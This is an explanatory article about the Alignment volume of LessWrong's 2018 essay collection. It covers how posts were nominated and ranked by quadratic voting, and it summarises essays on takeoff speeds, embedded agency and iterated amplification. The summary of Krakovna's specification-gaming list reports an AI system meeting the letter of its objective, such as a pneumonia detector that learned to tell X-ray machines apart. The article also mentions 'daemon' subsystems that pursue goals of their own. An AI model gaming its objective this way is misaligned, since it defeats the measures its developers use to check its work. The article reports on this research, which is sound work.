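# The Alignment volume of LessWrong's "A Map That Reflects the Territory" (2020)

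## What the Alignment volume is and why it was made

The Alignment volume is the fifth and last book of *A Map That Reflects the Territory*, a set of pocket-sized essay collections that the team behind the online forum LessWrong began selling on 1 December 2020. It contains ten pieces by seven writers, all first published online in 2018, about how to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want. LessWrong's users voted on the best posts of 2018, and the editors built the set from the ranking. In the set's title, the map stands for a person's beliefs and the territory for the world those beliefs should match.

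Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they give the system a stand-in, such as a score to maximise, and a capable system can find ways to raise the score that nobody intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but people who work on alignment worry about systems so powerful that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. In the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the LessWrong team wrote that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. They also wrote that researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, and they called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has no settled methods or standards yet.

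### LessWrong, karma and the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. He had been writing since 2006 on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to bring beliefs closer to reality. LessWrong continued with the same subject, which it called rationality, meaning ways of thinking that reliably arrive at truth and help people reach their goals. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In the LessWrong FAQ (2019), Ruby Bloom of the LessWrong team explains that the site discusses AI partly because Yudkowsky's posts drew in readers who cared about both subjects. Bloom adds that anyone who studies AI is studying how minds work, and some of what they learn applies to human minds.

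By 2015 the site had a fraction of its former activity, according to a history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Oliver Habryka put together a new team in 2017, which relaunched LessWrong on new software late that year. The essays in the book set date from the revived site's first full year.

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting points are called karma. A user's karma is the sum of the points on everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. On the scale that jimrandomh and other users have documented, someone with 1,000 karma adds two points with an ordinary vote and six with a "strong" vote, while a newcomer adds one point with either. The front page ranks posts by a formula that balances karma against age, so a popular post stays near the top for longer.

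The Alignment Forum is LessWrong's sister site for specialists. Habryka (2018) announced its opening in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* on 29 October 2018, after a two-month public trial. It replaced a forum that MIRI had run for the previous two years. Habryka wanted to solve a problem that most sciences have, which is that specialists need somewhere to talk to each other without explaining the basics, and newcomers need a way to be noticed. He therefore joined the two sites. Whatever members post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. In 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members, drawn from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI and from their collaborators.

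LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate karma, so an alignment post on LessWrong has two scores, one from all users and one from specialists. The book's editors worked from a vote on LessWrong, the larger and more general site, so people who had never done alignment research could help decide which alignment posts counted as the year's best.

Before the launch, Habryka's team arranged for researchers to write three introductory series for beginners, and it released about one post a day from them. The first post of the first series, *Embedded Agents* by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, came out on launch day and is now in the Alignment volume.

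### The set and its makers

The other four volumes are about people more than machines. On LessWrong's page for the books, the editors describe *Epistemology* as the study of how we come to know the world and *Agency* as the ability to act in it and control the future. *Coordination* is about how several agents work together, and *Curiosity* is about the desire to understand some part of reality.

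Each book measures 4 by 6 inches. Ben Pace writes in *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (2020) that the makers tried the books out on test readers and chose this size because people actually read them. All five together cost $29 on pre-order, including shipping. The team did not make the books for profit. It confirmed to a commenter that it had paid for one print run at a loss, and that any profit, which it thought unlikely, would go to the nonprofit behind the site.

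Pace made the books with Jacob Lagerros, who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Habryka, Bloom, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, Pace's colleagues on the LessWrong team, worked with them. The team took its current name, Lightcone Infrastructure, on 1 October 2021, ten months after the books went on sale. Habryka explained in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021) that the team was by then also building grant-making software and running an office, and that the old name had become confusing.

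The front covers do not show the year 2018, and several commenters under Pace's announcement thought they should. Howie Lempel argued that a reasonable reader who saw a LessWrong collection titled "Alignment" would expect the best posts on that subject from any year up to publication. The team had started with the title "The LessWrong Review 2018", but people who heard it thought that the book had come out in 2018, that its contents must be out of date, and that they had to find out what the "Review" was before they could buy it. So the team put the year in the first sentence on the back cover instead. This was a sensible way to sell books, but Lempel's point still holds for anyone who uses the Alignment volume as a guide to its subject, because everything LessWrong's users wrote about alignment in the site's first nine years was ineligible.

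### Why the team judged posts a year late

The set grew out of the 2018 Review, the first of LessWrong's annual reviews. In *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, Arnold (2019) gave the project three goals: to improve the long-term rewards and feedback that authors get, to produce a carefully chosen "Best of 2018" online and in print, and to establish what the community as a whole thinks of controversial posts.

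The first goal came from a complaint about karma and comments, the main rewards available to an author on LessWrong. Arnold thought that both pushed people towards clickbait and controversy. A careful post often gets few comments, because it leaves less to criticise or because criticising it would take more effort or expertise than most readers can offer. This is true of many technical posts on alignment, though Arnold did not single them out. People also tended to forget a post once it had dropped off the front page, and an author whose rough notes had become the best reference on a subject had little reason to go back and tidy them.

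Arnold's solution was to evaluate posts a year later, when the initial excitement had faded and readers could ask whether a post had become a tool they used. He was surest of this part of the plan. He had not decided whether open voting or a few trusted judges would work better, and his colleagues disagreed about what kind of evaluation would be useful. He had also heard many complaints about peer review in science, where reviewing is thankless and the quality varies widely.

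Arnold took his model from an earlier strategy document of Habryka's. In physics, new ideas go into journals, and those that prove important and true end up in textbooks, which the next generation learns from. LessWrong had something like journals but no equivalent of textbooks. Its moderators curated about three posts a week, but a post only had to make a good point to qualify, and a much stricter standard would have left almost nothing to curate. Arnold preferred to let people post freely and then add increasing levels of reward, with the highest going to posts that had passed review and, in most cases, been rewritten at least once.

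The third goal addresses a different weakness of karma. A post that everybody thinks is true and important can have the same high score as one that offers an exciting guess. The only other sign of disagreement is the comment section, where a vocal minority writes most of the comments. Arnold hoped that a retrospective vote would show which posts people found useful and which they thought were sound.

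This was a lot to ask of work on alignment. A year is long enough to find out whether other researchers have taken up an idea, but not whether the idea is right, because much of the writing from 2018 was about machines that nobody had yet built.

### The argument over printing a book

The Review could have ended with a list on the website, but Arnold had two reasons for printing a book. He found something "literally weighty" in seeing one's work in print, which made a book a better prize than another badge on the site. A printed page is also much harder to change than a blog post, so authors would have a reason to fix their essays first. Habryka made a similar point when the books came out, saying that the finality of a physical book gives the yearly review some real stakes.

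The other reasons concerned readers. In *LessWrong Books*, his launch post on Product Hunt, Lagerros wrote that a book allows more focused reading than a screen and gives newcomers to the community a clear place to start. He also repeated Arnold's argument that honouring essays two years after they were written would encourage work that keeps its value. Pace had in mind people who read best away from distractions, and those who want LessWrong's best posts without checking the site regularly.

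In January 2020 the team published the results of the vote in *2018 Review*. One commenter noticed how few people had voted on each post and argued that the book could not be worth the trouble unless those voters planned to buy fifty copies each. The commenter saw little demand for the book, suspected that the team mainly wanted to be able to say it had published one, and asked what failure would have looked like.

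Someone asked in return why only voters would want to buy it. Another user thought that a run of a hundred copies could make sense as a souvenir for insiders, though not as commercial publishing. A team member gave a fuller answer that went back to Arnold's goals, saying that LessWrong, like the rest of the internet, pays too much attention to whatever is currently popular, which makes it hard for people to build on each other's ideas. The Review was an experiment in countering this, and the team member was not yet sure how well it had worked. A second team member granted that the project had "very high costs" and said it was "not obvious that it was worth it, but still quite possible", because many of the benefits would come slowly and be hard to measure. The doubter called that a sensible position.

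The doubter was wrong about demand. A user later added to the thread, with some surprise, that the team had sold 1,000 copies. But sales settle the objection only if the book is judged as a product. Arnold saw it first of all as a prize, which succeeds if authors write better posts in the hope of winning it. Nobody in the thread proposed a way to measure that.

### How the volume introduces itself

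In their introduction to *Alignment*, the editors give two reasons for including a book about AI in a set about human reasoning. The first is that the laws of reasoning and decision-making apply in much the same way to all agents, human or artificial. For example, if probability theory describes how a person should revise beliefs in response to evidence, it also describes how a computer should. The second is that many of the deepest insights about rationality on LessWrong came from users who were trying to understand and align AI.

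The volume includes disagreement about how far those laws go. In the last piece, Rohin Shah argues that a system can satisfy the standard rules of consistent choice without pursuing goals in any worrying sense.

The second excuse is that the technology is important. People are building AI now, so their choices about its design have the most influence now, and a rational person will naturally take an interest. The editors quote the mathematician I. J. Good: "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ...". They do not mention the historical reason Bloom gives in the FAQ, that LessWrong's founder was already working on AI safety and attracted readers who shared his concern. That history probably explains the fifth book at least as well as the two arguments do.

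The editors advise readers who do not know the field to treat the essays as letters between scientists in an unfamiliar discipline. They say that some terms will go unexplained, but that the authors will try to speak plainly and make the structure of their arguments clear. The most abstract ideas come with hand-drawn cartoons.

Pace recommended the whole set as a gift for friends and family who had never read LessWrong, but warned that the Alignment book would be "tough reading" for anyone who had not followed the discussion. To help them, the book starts with questions about AI progress and risk before moving on to the open research problems. At least one beginner reports having had this kind of difficulty. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, they say they took up the subject in late 2021 and started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*, the series that begins with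 *Embedded Agents*, because it was first on the list of recommended introductions. They found it a confusing place to start, but came to appreciate it later.

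## How the 2018 posts were nominated, reviewed and scored

LessWrong's users wrote more than 2,000 posts in 2018, too many to reread, so the team narrowed them down in stages. In *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, Arnold planned a nomination phase ending on 1 December 2019, then a month of reviews and a week of voting. Voting closed later than planned, on 19 January 2020.

### Nominations and reviews

Only users with fairly high karma could nominate posts, and a post needed two nominations to advance. These users wrote 207 nominations, and 75 posts qualified. Arnold later thought this simple filter had done much of the sorting, because a nomination showed that someone had used the post and was willing to say so.

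Anyone could write a review. Nominated authors could opt out of the process, and none did. The team wanted criticism at this stage, and its appeal to users, *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, compares a nomination to an invitation to the grown-ups' table, where scrutiny is a sign of respect. Around the time of the appeal, 32 people had written 82 reviews, 24 of them by authors looking back at their own posts. By the end, 39 users had written 120 reviews.

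Arnold and Pace let reviewing and voting overlap, partly because they wanted more reviews and expected voters to write some. Voters could read the reviews beside each post and change their votes until the deadline. But only 72 reviews existed when voting opened, so anyone who voted immediately and didn't return missed the two-fifths of reviews that were written later.

Some users thought there were too few reviews. A team member replied that about 130 people with 1,000 karma or more visited the site in a given week, and that 20 to 25% of them were writing reviews. The more optimistic people on the team had planned for having to write all the reviews themselves.

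Several users who did not take part said that reviewing felt like work. One estimated the expected prize money at about $40 an hour, but argued that the real figure was much lower because any single review would most likely earn nothing. Another rejected the whole project because they thought readers should judge posts for themselves.

Most LessWrong essays are also hard to review because they state one or two big ideas and spend the rest of their length explaining them. A reviewer finds little evidence to check and has to accept or challenge the theory as a whole. This applies quite strongly to writing about alignment. Arnold agreed that reviewing such essays was hard, and suggested that reviewers could list the questions that would have to be answered before anyone could tell whether the post was right.

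The team had promised $2,000 for the top three to five posts and up to $2,000 for reviewers, and it announced the winners in December 2020. Demski and Garrabrant got $200 each for the winning post, *Embedded Agents*. Review prizes were $300, $200 or $100. Vanessa Kosoy won $300 for reviews of three posts, including Shah's piece on consistent choice and *Realism about Rationality*, in which Richard Ngo questions whether intelligence has neat underlying laws. Ngo and Shah received $50 each for their part in the discussion.

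### The ballot

In *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, Pace proposed a way for voters to show how much better they thought one post was than another. Each voter has 500 points to spend on votes. The first vote for a post takes one point, the second takes two, and the nth takes n. Casting n votes for one post therefore takes 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 points. The method is called "quadratic" because this total is roughly half of n squared.

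In Pace's example, a voter gives 5 votes to post A, 8 to post B and 1 to post C. The 5 votes use 15 points, the 8 votes use 36 and the single vote uses 1, for a total of 52 points for 14 votes. Votes against a post use the same number of points as votes for it.

If every vote took one point, a voter who cared most about one post would do best to put all 500 points on it. Because each further vote for a post takes more points than the last, voters stop when the next vote is no longer worth the points to them. Someone who gives one post 8 votes and another 4 therefore values the first about twice as much. A commenter pointed out that votes would not be proportional to value if the points per vote rose differently. If the nth vote took n squared points, for instance, people would stop at the square root of what the post was worth to them.

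A voter's 500 points allowed at most 31 votes on a single post. One voter cast 30 votes against *Realism about Rationality*, which used 465 points at the announced rates and left 35 for everything else. A commenter wondered whether the software had accidentally inflated a single "No" from someone who had rated nothing else. The team had foreseen that case and capped the conversion of a single "No" at six votes, so the voter must have cast the 30 votes deliberately.

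Pace could fill in a ballot for 75 posts in about 20 minutes, but Arnold needed about two hours of heavy work and thought that most people would find the system too complicated. The team therefore let voters start by sorting the posts into five buckets, "No", "Neutral", "Good", "Important" and "Crucial". The software turned these into quadratic votes, which people could adjust or leave alone. In *Voting Phase UI*, Arnold, writing as Raemon (2019), explained that the scale had only one negative step because the team, when testing voting systems, had found few posts that it expected anyone to mark down much. Voters who felt more strongly could add negative votes afterwards.

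"Neutral" was the default, and about 71% of all possible votes stayed there. It covered posts that a voter had read and found unremarkable, and posts the voter had never opened. The team told voters that they didn't have to read everything and could vote weakly on posts they had skimmed. This was reasonable advice for people facing 75 essays, but it meant that a post with few readers had little chance of a high score, however good it was.

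The vote was open to the 430 users with at least 1,000 karma, and 59 of them (14%) took part. Turnout looks higher when compared with the about 130 eligible users who visited in a typical week, but some voters may no longer have visited often, since the team also emailed inactive users.

### How the AI posts ranked

Twenty of the 75 posts were about AI. The results post, *2018 Review*, lists the ten that did best:

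| Place among AI posts | Post | Author | Place among all 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Embedded Agents* | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | 1 |
| 2 | *The Rocket Alignment Problem* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2 |
| 3 | *Arguments about fast takeoff* | Paul Christiano | 4 |
| 4 | *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* | Abram Demski | 6 |
| 5 | *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* | Rohin Shah | 13 |
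| 6 | *Robustness to Scale* | Scott Garrabrant | joint 15 |
| 7 | *Paul's research agenda FAQ* | zhukeepa | outside the top 15 |
| 8 | *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* | Abram Demski | outside the top 15 |
| 9 | *Specification gaming examples in AI* | Vika | outside the top 15 |
| 10 | *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Larks | outside the top 15 |

A post's score is the number of votes for it minus the number against. *Embedded Agents* scored 209 and *The Rocket Alignment Problem* 183. Scores then dropped to 133 for the third-placed post, an essay by Yudkowsky on honest argument, and to 98 for Christiano's piece on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One voter gave *Embedded Agents* 17 votes, which used 153 points, nearly a third of that voter's allotted points.

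AI posts made up 27% of the ballot but took six of the top 16 places, counting the tie for fifteenth. Every post on the ballot received at least five votes in favour, and *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* was the only one that nobody voted against. It came only eighth among the AI posts, presumably because strong votes raise a score much more than broad but mild support does.

### What went wrong

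For the first half of the voting period, the page listed the posts in the same order for every voter, from fewest nominations to most. A user, gjm, noticed this and predicted that posts near the top would get more votes. Bloom checked and found that 15 to 30% more people had voted on roughly the first 15 posts than on the rest. The team then shuffled the order for each user. An early look at the data suggested that about as many people had voted on the most-nominated posts, at the bottom of the page, as on those at the top, and that fewer had voted on the posts in the middle.

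The team also miscalculated how many points votes used. Its simple equation went wrong for negative numbers, which the team had missed, so the first vote against any post used no points. The formula n(n + 1)/2 would produce this error, since it gives 0 for −1 instead of 1, and 45 for −10 instead of 55. Under the correct calculation, 18 voters had exceeded their point limit, so the team removed one vote from each of their negative ratings. A few posts moved one place in the ranking, and fewer moved two or three.

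One voter spent 10,000 points, though the limit was 500. The voting page showed totals over 500 in red but did not block them. The team had planned to scale down ballots that were slightly over, but scaling this one to 500 would have reduced most of its votes to zero, and nobody could tell how the voter would have voted within the limit. The team discarded the ballot without looking up who had cast it or which posts it affected.

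In *Reviewing the Review*, his February 2020 assessment of the project, Arnold wrote that the vote had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. He believed that prestige on LessWrong mostly follows those qualities and that the results were mostly sound. His main evidence for the concern was the post *Affordance Widths*, which finished on −140. He doubted that voters who did not know the author's name would have given it close to that score.

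One of those voters explained in the comments that they thought the essay was only mediocre, but had marked it down heavily because of what they knew about the author and because they believed the essay served to justify the author's behaviour. They took the question to be whether the post belonged in a "Best of 2018", all things considered. Arnold replied that this was a fair way to use the ballot and that the problem was with the ballot.

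The team had combined everything into one vote because, if it had asked voters to judge only the quality of the reasoning and then used the answers to fill a book, voters who ignored the instruction would have had more influence than those who followed it. Arnold proposed a survey for the following year, asking separately whether a post was useful, whether it was well reasoned and whether it should appear in a public book.

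*Affordance Widths* is not about AI, but reputation can raise a score as well as lower it. When the team announced the prizes, a user remarked that it felt a bit silly to let Yudkowsky compete on a site he had founded. Someone replied that he had not come first. His posts came second and third, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much his reputation helped.

### Quinn's doubts, and a trick that sometimes works

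Jameson Quinn, whose introduction to voting theory tied for fifteenth place in the vote, was sceptical of quadratic voting from the start. Commenting on Pace's proposal, Quinn argued that the mathematical results behind quadratic voting assume individuals who vote strategically, each trying to get the most from their points. Real people mostly vote strategically when there are rival factions. Factions coordinate, however, and Quinn thought quadratic voting was no better than other methods at resisting coordinated groups, and possibly worse. Patches to the system also tend to create two new problems each.

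Quinn was about 70% sure of each of the four claims, which gives roughly a 25% chance that all four hold. Quinn put the chance that quadratic voting was a bad idea higher, at about 50%, because the case against it did not need every claim to be perfectly true. In a later comment Quinn softened considerably and called the Review "nearly the ideal use case" for quadratic voting, since the voters were engaged and nerdy, respected one another and had few factions. Quinn's suggestion that people also be allowed to give simple ratings was close to what the team built.

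Quinn also asked whether the best set of winners would give 30% of the book to posts that 30% of voters love and the rest dislike, or would contain only posts that everyone finds acceptable. Pace's system adds up the votes without reserving a share of the book for either side. A keen minority can raise a post's score, but equally keen opponents can bring it back down. This matters because a quarter of the posts on the ballot belonged to a technical specialty.

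After the results came out, a commenter described a way to get more out of the same 500 points. Only the differences between a voter's ratings affect the ranking, so a voter who rates 5 posts out of 50 at 10 and the rest at 0 could instead rate those 5 at 9 and the other 45 at −1, with the same effect. The commenter calculated the points used as simply the square of each vote, which gives 500 for the first way and 450 for the second.

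Under the actual ballot's point scale, this tactic saves almost nothing. Giving five posts 10 votes each takes 5 × 55 = 275 points. Giving them 9 each takes 225, and one negative vote on each of 45 other posts takes another 45, for a total of 270. With all 75 posts on the ballot, the tactic would require 70 negative votes and 295 points in total, more than voting honestly. While the ballot mistakenly charged no points for the first negative vote on a post, the same tactic took 225 points however many posts the voter marked down.

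The trick does work with the correct point values for someone who supports many posts. Giving 20 posts 6 votes each takes 420 points, while giving them 5 each and the remaining 55 posts −1 each takes 355. Authors had another reason to use it, since they could vote against everyone else's work but not for their own.

One commenter subtracted 2 from every rating and doubted that anyone else had done anything similar. Few people seem to have, since positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one. Another voter considered it but preferred to send the editors a strong signal about a few underrated posts. The obvious fix is to adjust each ballot so that its votes average zero, but a team member was reluctant because a negative vote would then no longer mean that the voter disliked the post.

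### How far to trust the ranking

Between 10 and 20 people voted on most posts, with a median of 17. Pace calculated in *2018 Review* that a change of 10 to 15 points would move a post about ten places up or down. Two or three people with moderately strong opinions, or one person with an extreme opinion, could cause such a change. He considered the ranking accurate to within about ten places and thought the technical mistakes had added little to the noise.

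The ranking is firmer at the top. Only 26 points separate *Embedded Agents* from *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, so a single voter who gave all their votes to the latter could have reversed their order, but the next post is another 50 points down. Further down, a gap of ten places is still wide on a list of 75. Scores alone gave good grounds for choosing the first four AI posts, but hardly any for preferring the tenth to the eleventh.

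The vote measured something other than karma. The correlation between a post's karma and its score was 0.355, or 0.425 without *Affordance Widths*, so karma accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores. *Arbital Postmortem*, the 2018 post with the most karma, was not among the Review's winners. Scores rose fairly steadily with karma up to about 150 karma, but the relationship was weaker above that.

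One commenter took this as weak evidence that very popular posts attract votes simply because they are popular. A team member offered another explanation, that every ordinary vote on the site had counted at the user's full strength until June 2018, which could have inflated the totals of popular posts from earlier in the year. Even the modest correlation that remains may exist partly because people probably voted on posts they had read, and more of them had read the high-karma ones. One user had not voted because they no longer remembered most of the posts and did not want to reread them all. They thought that whoever chose the essays for the book should perhaps give karma at least as much weight as the votes.

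## How the ranking became a book, and what its ten pieces argue

The editors took the 44 top-ranked posts from the vote and cut three for lack of space. Ben Pace named the three when a reader asked. Larks' *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, a guide for donors to what each AI safety organisation had produced that year, was nearly long enough to fill another book and would have dated quickly. Katja Grace's *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* shared more than half of its ideas with Christiano's post on takeoff, which had ranked higher. The only one not about AI was Scott Alexander's *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, about how few of the site's users had profited from hearing about Bitcoin early.

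In AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace wrote that Christiano had "basically the same idea at the same time". Both doubted that there would be a sudden jump, so the cut removed a second statement of the same view. No essay in the volume argues for the opposite view.

The books contain only 41 of the selected posts, but the published contents list has 44 entries because the editors added a few pieces for context. Pace did not name the additions, but Yudkowsky's *Response to FAQ on Iterated Amplification* must be one, since it began as a comment and users could only nominate posts. *Hyperbolic Growth* is probably another, because it is missing from LessWrong's own list of the posts in *Alignment*. Yudkowsky's *Challenges* may be the third. The computer scientist William Gasarch counted 45 essays in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022), apparently because he treated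 two linked pieces by Grace in *Curiosity* as separate.

| Order | Title in the book | Author | Title on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Hyperbolic Growth* | Paul Christiano | not in LessWrong's list |
| 2 | *Specification Gaming Examples in AI* | Victoria Krakovna | same |
| 3 | *Takeoff Speeds* | Paul Christiano | *Arguments about fast takeoff* |
| 4 | *The Rocket Alignment Problem* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | same |
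| 5 | *Embedded Agents* | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | same |
| 6 | *FAQ about Iterated Amplification* | Alex Zhu | *Paul's research agenda FAQ* |
| 7 | *Challenges to Christiano's Iterated Amplification Proposal* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* |
| 8 | *Response to FAQ on Iterated Amplification* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | a comment, without a title |
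| 9 | *Robustness to Scale* | Scott Garrabrant | same |
| 10 | *Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal-Directed Behavior* | Rohin Shah | same, later with "entail" for "imply" |

Several posts about AI went into other volumes. Demski's *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* is in *Epistemology*, and his piece on the untrollable mathematician is in *Curiosity*. *Curiosity* also includes Christiano's *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?*, which is about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could still contain a "daemon", a part that pursues a goal of its own. When the team counted only Alignment Forum users' votes, this post rose into the top ten of the whole ballot, according to a comment under *2018 Review*. Gasarch thought it might have fitted better in the Alignment volume.

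### Growth, loopholes and takeoff

*Hyperbolic Growth* opens the volume with economics. An economy that grows exponentially takes the same length of time for every doubling. Christiano's claim is that world output has behaved differently over the long run. Its doublings have come faster and faster, so a hyperbola describes history better than an exponential curve does. The simplest equation for such growth is

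dY/dt = cY^(1+α)

where Y is output, c is a constant and α measures how strongly a larger economy speeds up its own growth. If α is zero, growth is exponential. If α is positive, the solution is Y = [αc(T − t)]^(−1/α), which becomes infinite at a definite date T. With α = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy whose doublings took 16, 8, 4 and 2 years, and so on, would get through infinitely many of them in 32 years.

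The mechanism is a feedback loop. A larger economy can support more people and more research, which produce better technology, which makes the economy larger. No real economy becomes infinite, so something must break the pattern before date T. But on this view, explosive growth would continue a very old trend, to which the steady growth of recent decades is an exception.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* charts how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. The points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in the early twenty-first century, though the trend broke off around 1960. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions the older part of the line, and compares the hyperbolic account with one in which growth stepped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Christiano's broader point could still hold, because one great acceleration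 is a precedent for another. The mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is a bigger problem for anyone who takes date T literally. If better AI helps to build better AI, growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time needed to build each new system shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time always stays above some minimum, growth may be faster than exponential but will not become infinite at any finite date.

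The second piece is about what powerful systems might do with their abilities. Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as Vika, collects cases of specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not intend. In one case, a deep-learning model seemed good at detecting pneumonia in X-rays, but only because the more serious cases had come from a different X-ray machine and the model had learned to tell the machines apart. Its answers were right, so the designers' measure showed nothing wrong. This method would not work in a hospital with only one machine.

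The list is good evidence that the problem exists, since people built and ran these systems, but it can't show how common it is, because nobody collects the systems that behaved as intended. Most of the cases are harmless, and whether people could catch a dangerous one in time depends partly on how quickly AI improves.

Christiano takes up that question in *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay he published on his own blog in 2018. The LessWrong post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, is a short version of it, and the book uses the essay's title. He expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world economic output will double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A reader pointed out that this is trivially true if the intervals can overlap, since an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over the four years ending at the same moment. The four-year doubling therefore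 has to finish before the one-year doubling begins.

Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Another commenter found the name misleading because it suggests decades of gradual change. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the period before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. People who believe in a fast takeoff expect somebody to gain an overwhelming advantage suddenly, in a world much like that of 2018. A safety plan designed for one of these worlds may be useless in the other.

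Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. He concludes that the worse version should come first and change the economy first. He thinks history mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The best counterargument Christiano knew of compared humans with chimpanzees. If the worse AGI resembled a chimp, it would be of little use, and the next step up would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimps for scientific ability, whereas developers will try to make each AI system as useful as they can. A commenter then asked about the gap between ordinary people and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as theirs. Christiano thought his reply still applied, but less strongly,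 because evolution had come closer to selecting humans for technical ability.

Christiano dealt with self-improvement in the same way. An AGI might improve itself, but a worse AGI would already have been improving itself more slowly. This argument works only if no vital ingredient is missing until the end. One commenter suggested that a new algorithm might suddenly make a hard problem easy. Christiano said that even one such example with real economic impact would make him more sympathetic to the fast view.

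He also said he did not feel he understood that view, and asked its supporters to explain it. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, complained that after 14 months he had found no convincing reply longer than a comment. Yudkowsky did not debate Christiano at length until 2021, too late for the book. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so his own view was much less one-sided than the volume.

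### Rockets and agents inside the world

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* is a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI. Alfonso asks why she spends her time on imaginary cannonballs that circle the Earth forever. He thinks engineers should build a rocket, point it at the Moon and steer around any problems on the way. Beth answers that nobody knows where to point the rocket even in the simplest case, with no wind or air resistance, and that more engineering will not provide the missing knowledge.

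The dialogue explains very well why MIRI worked on idealised puzzles that no AI company seemed to need solved, but it gives less reason to think the puzzles would lead anywhere. Readers side with Beth because they know that Newton found a compact law of gravity. Nobody had found a comparable law for intelligence, and Ngo, in *Realism about Rationality*, doubted that one existed.

Demski and Garrabrant present the puzzles in *Embedded Agents*. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei sits outside his game, can hold a full model of it and affects it only through the controls. Emmy is part of the world she is reasoning about. Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei. *AI Alignment 2018 2019 Review*, a survey of the field, makes the same distinction, saying that theorists understand agents fairly well if they assume a clean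 separation from the environment, and much less well otherwise.

Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four subproblems:

- Decision theory: Alexei can compare what each button would do. Emmy's own decision is one of the events in the world she is modelling, so it is unclear what she should imagine when she considers an action she will not take.
- Embedded world-models: Emmy has to fit a useful picture of the world, herself included, into a mind much smaller than the world.
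- Robust delegation: Emmy may want to build a successor more intelligent than she is. She then has to make sure that it serves her goals, although she cannot predict what it will do. People who build advanced AI have the same problem.
- Subsystem alignment: Parts of Emmy may do their own reasoning and work against the whole. Christiano's daemons would be an example.

"Embedded Agents" warns against treating the four subproblems as separate, since all of them come from the same fact about Emmy's position. The book includes only this opening post from the *Embedded Agency* series. It omits the later posts, which take the subproblems one at a time, and so leaves out most of the work on the questions it raises.

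### Iterated amplification and its critic

The next three pieces concern iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a strong aligned AI out of weaker ones. Gasarch estimated that the subject takes up about a third of the volume. Zhu wrote the FAQ to clear up common misunderstandings and said that it was not meant as an introduction, but the book offers no other. The procedure itself is fairly simple:

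1. Start with a trusted person and train an AI system to imitate that person's answers to questions.
2. Amplify the person by providing many copies of the system as assistants. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to the copies and combines their answers.
3. Distil the result by training a new system to imitate the whole team. The new system should be nearly as capable as the team and much faster.
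4. Give the person copies of the new system and repeat.

If H is the person and A_n is the nth system, then A_(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n)). The designers need only a step that makes a system more capable without making its motives worse, so nobody has to write down what people want. Christiano hopes that if each step preserves alignment, the whole sequence will too. The system being trained is never much more capable than the aligned team that oversees it.

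Zhu explains that the system does not need a complete theory of human values either. It needs to be corrigible, meaning it keeps its overseers informed and lets them correct it. It also has to be competitive, because people will still use an unsafe system if the safe one works much worse.

Yudkowsky's *Challenges* began as a set of notes, and he later inserted Christiano's replies. He admitted that he might be criticising a straw version of the proposal. His overall complaint was that Christiano had an answer to each objection, but the answers seemed to make other problems worse. Yudkowsky could see no single version of the scheme that met all the objections.

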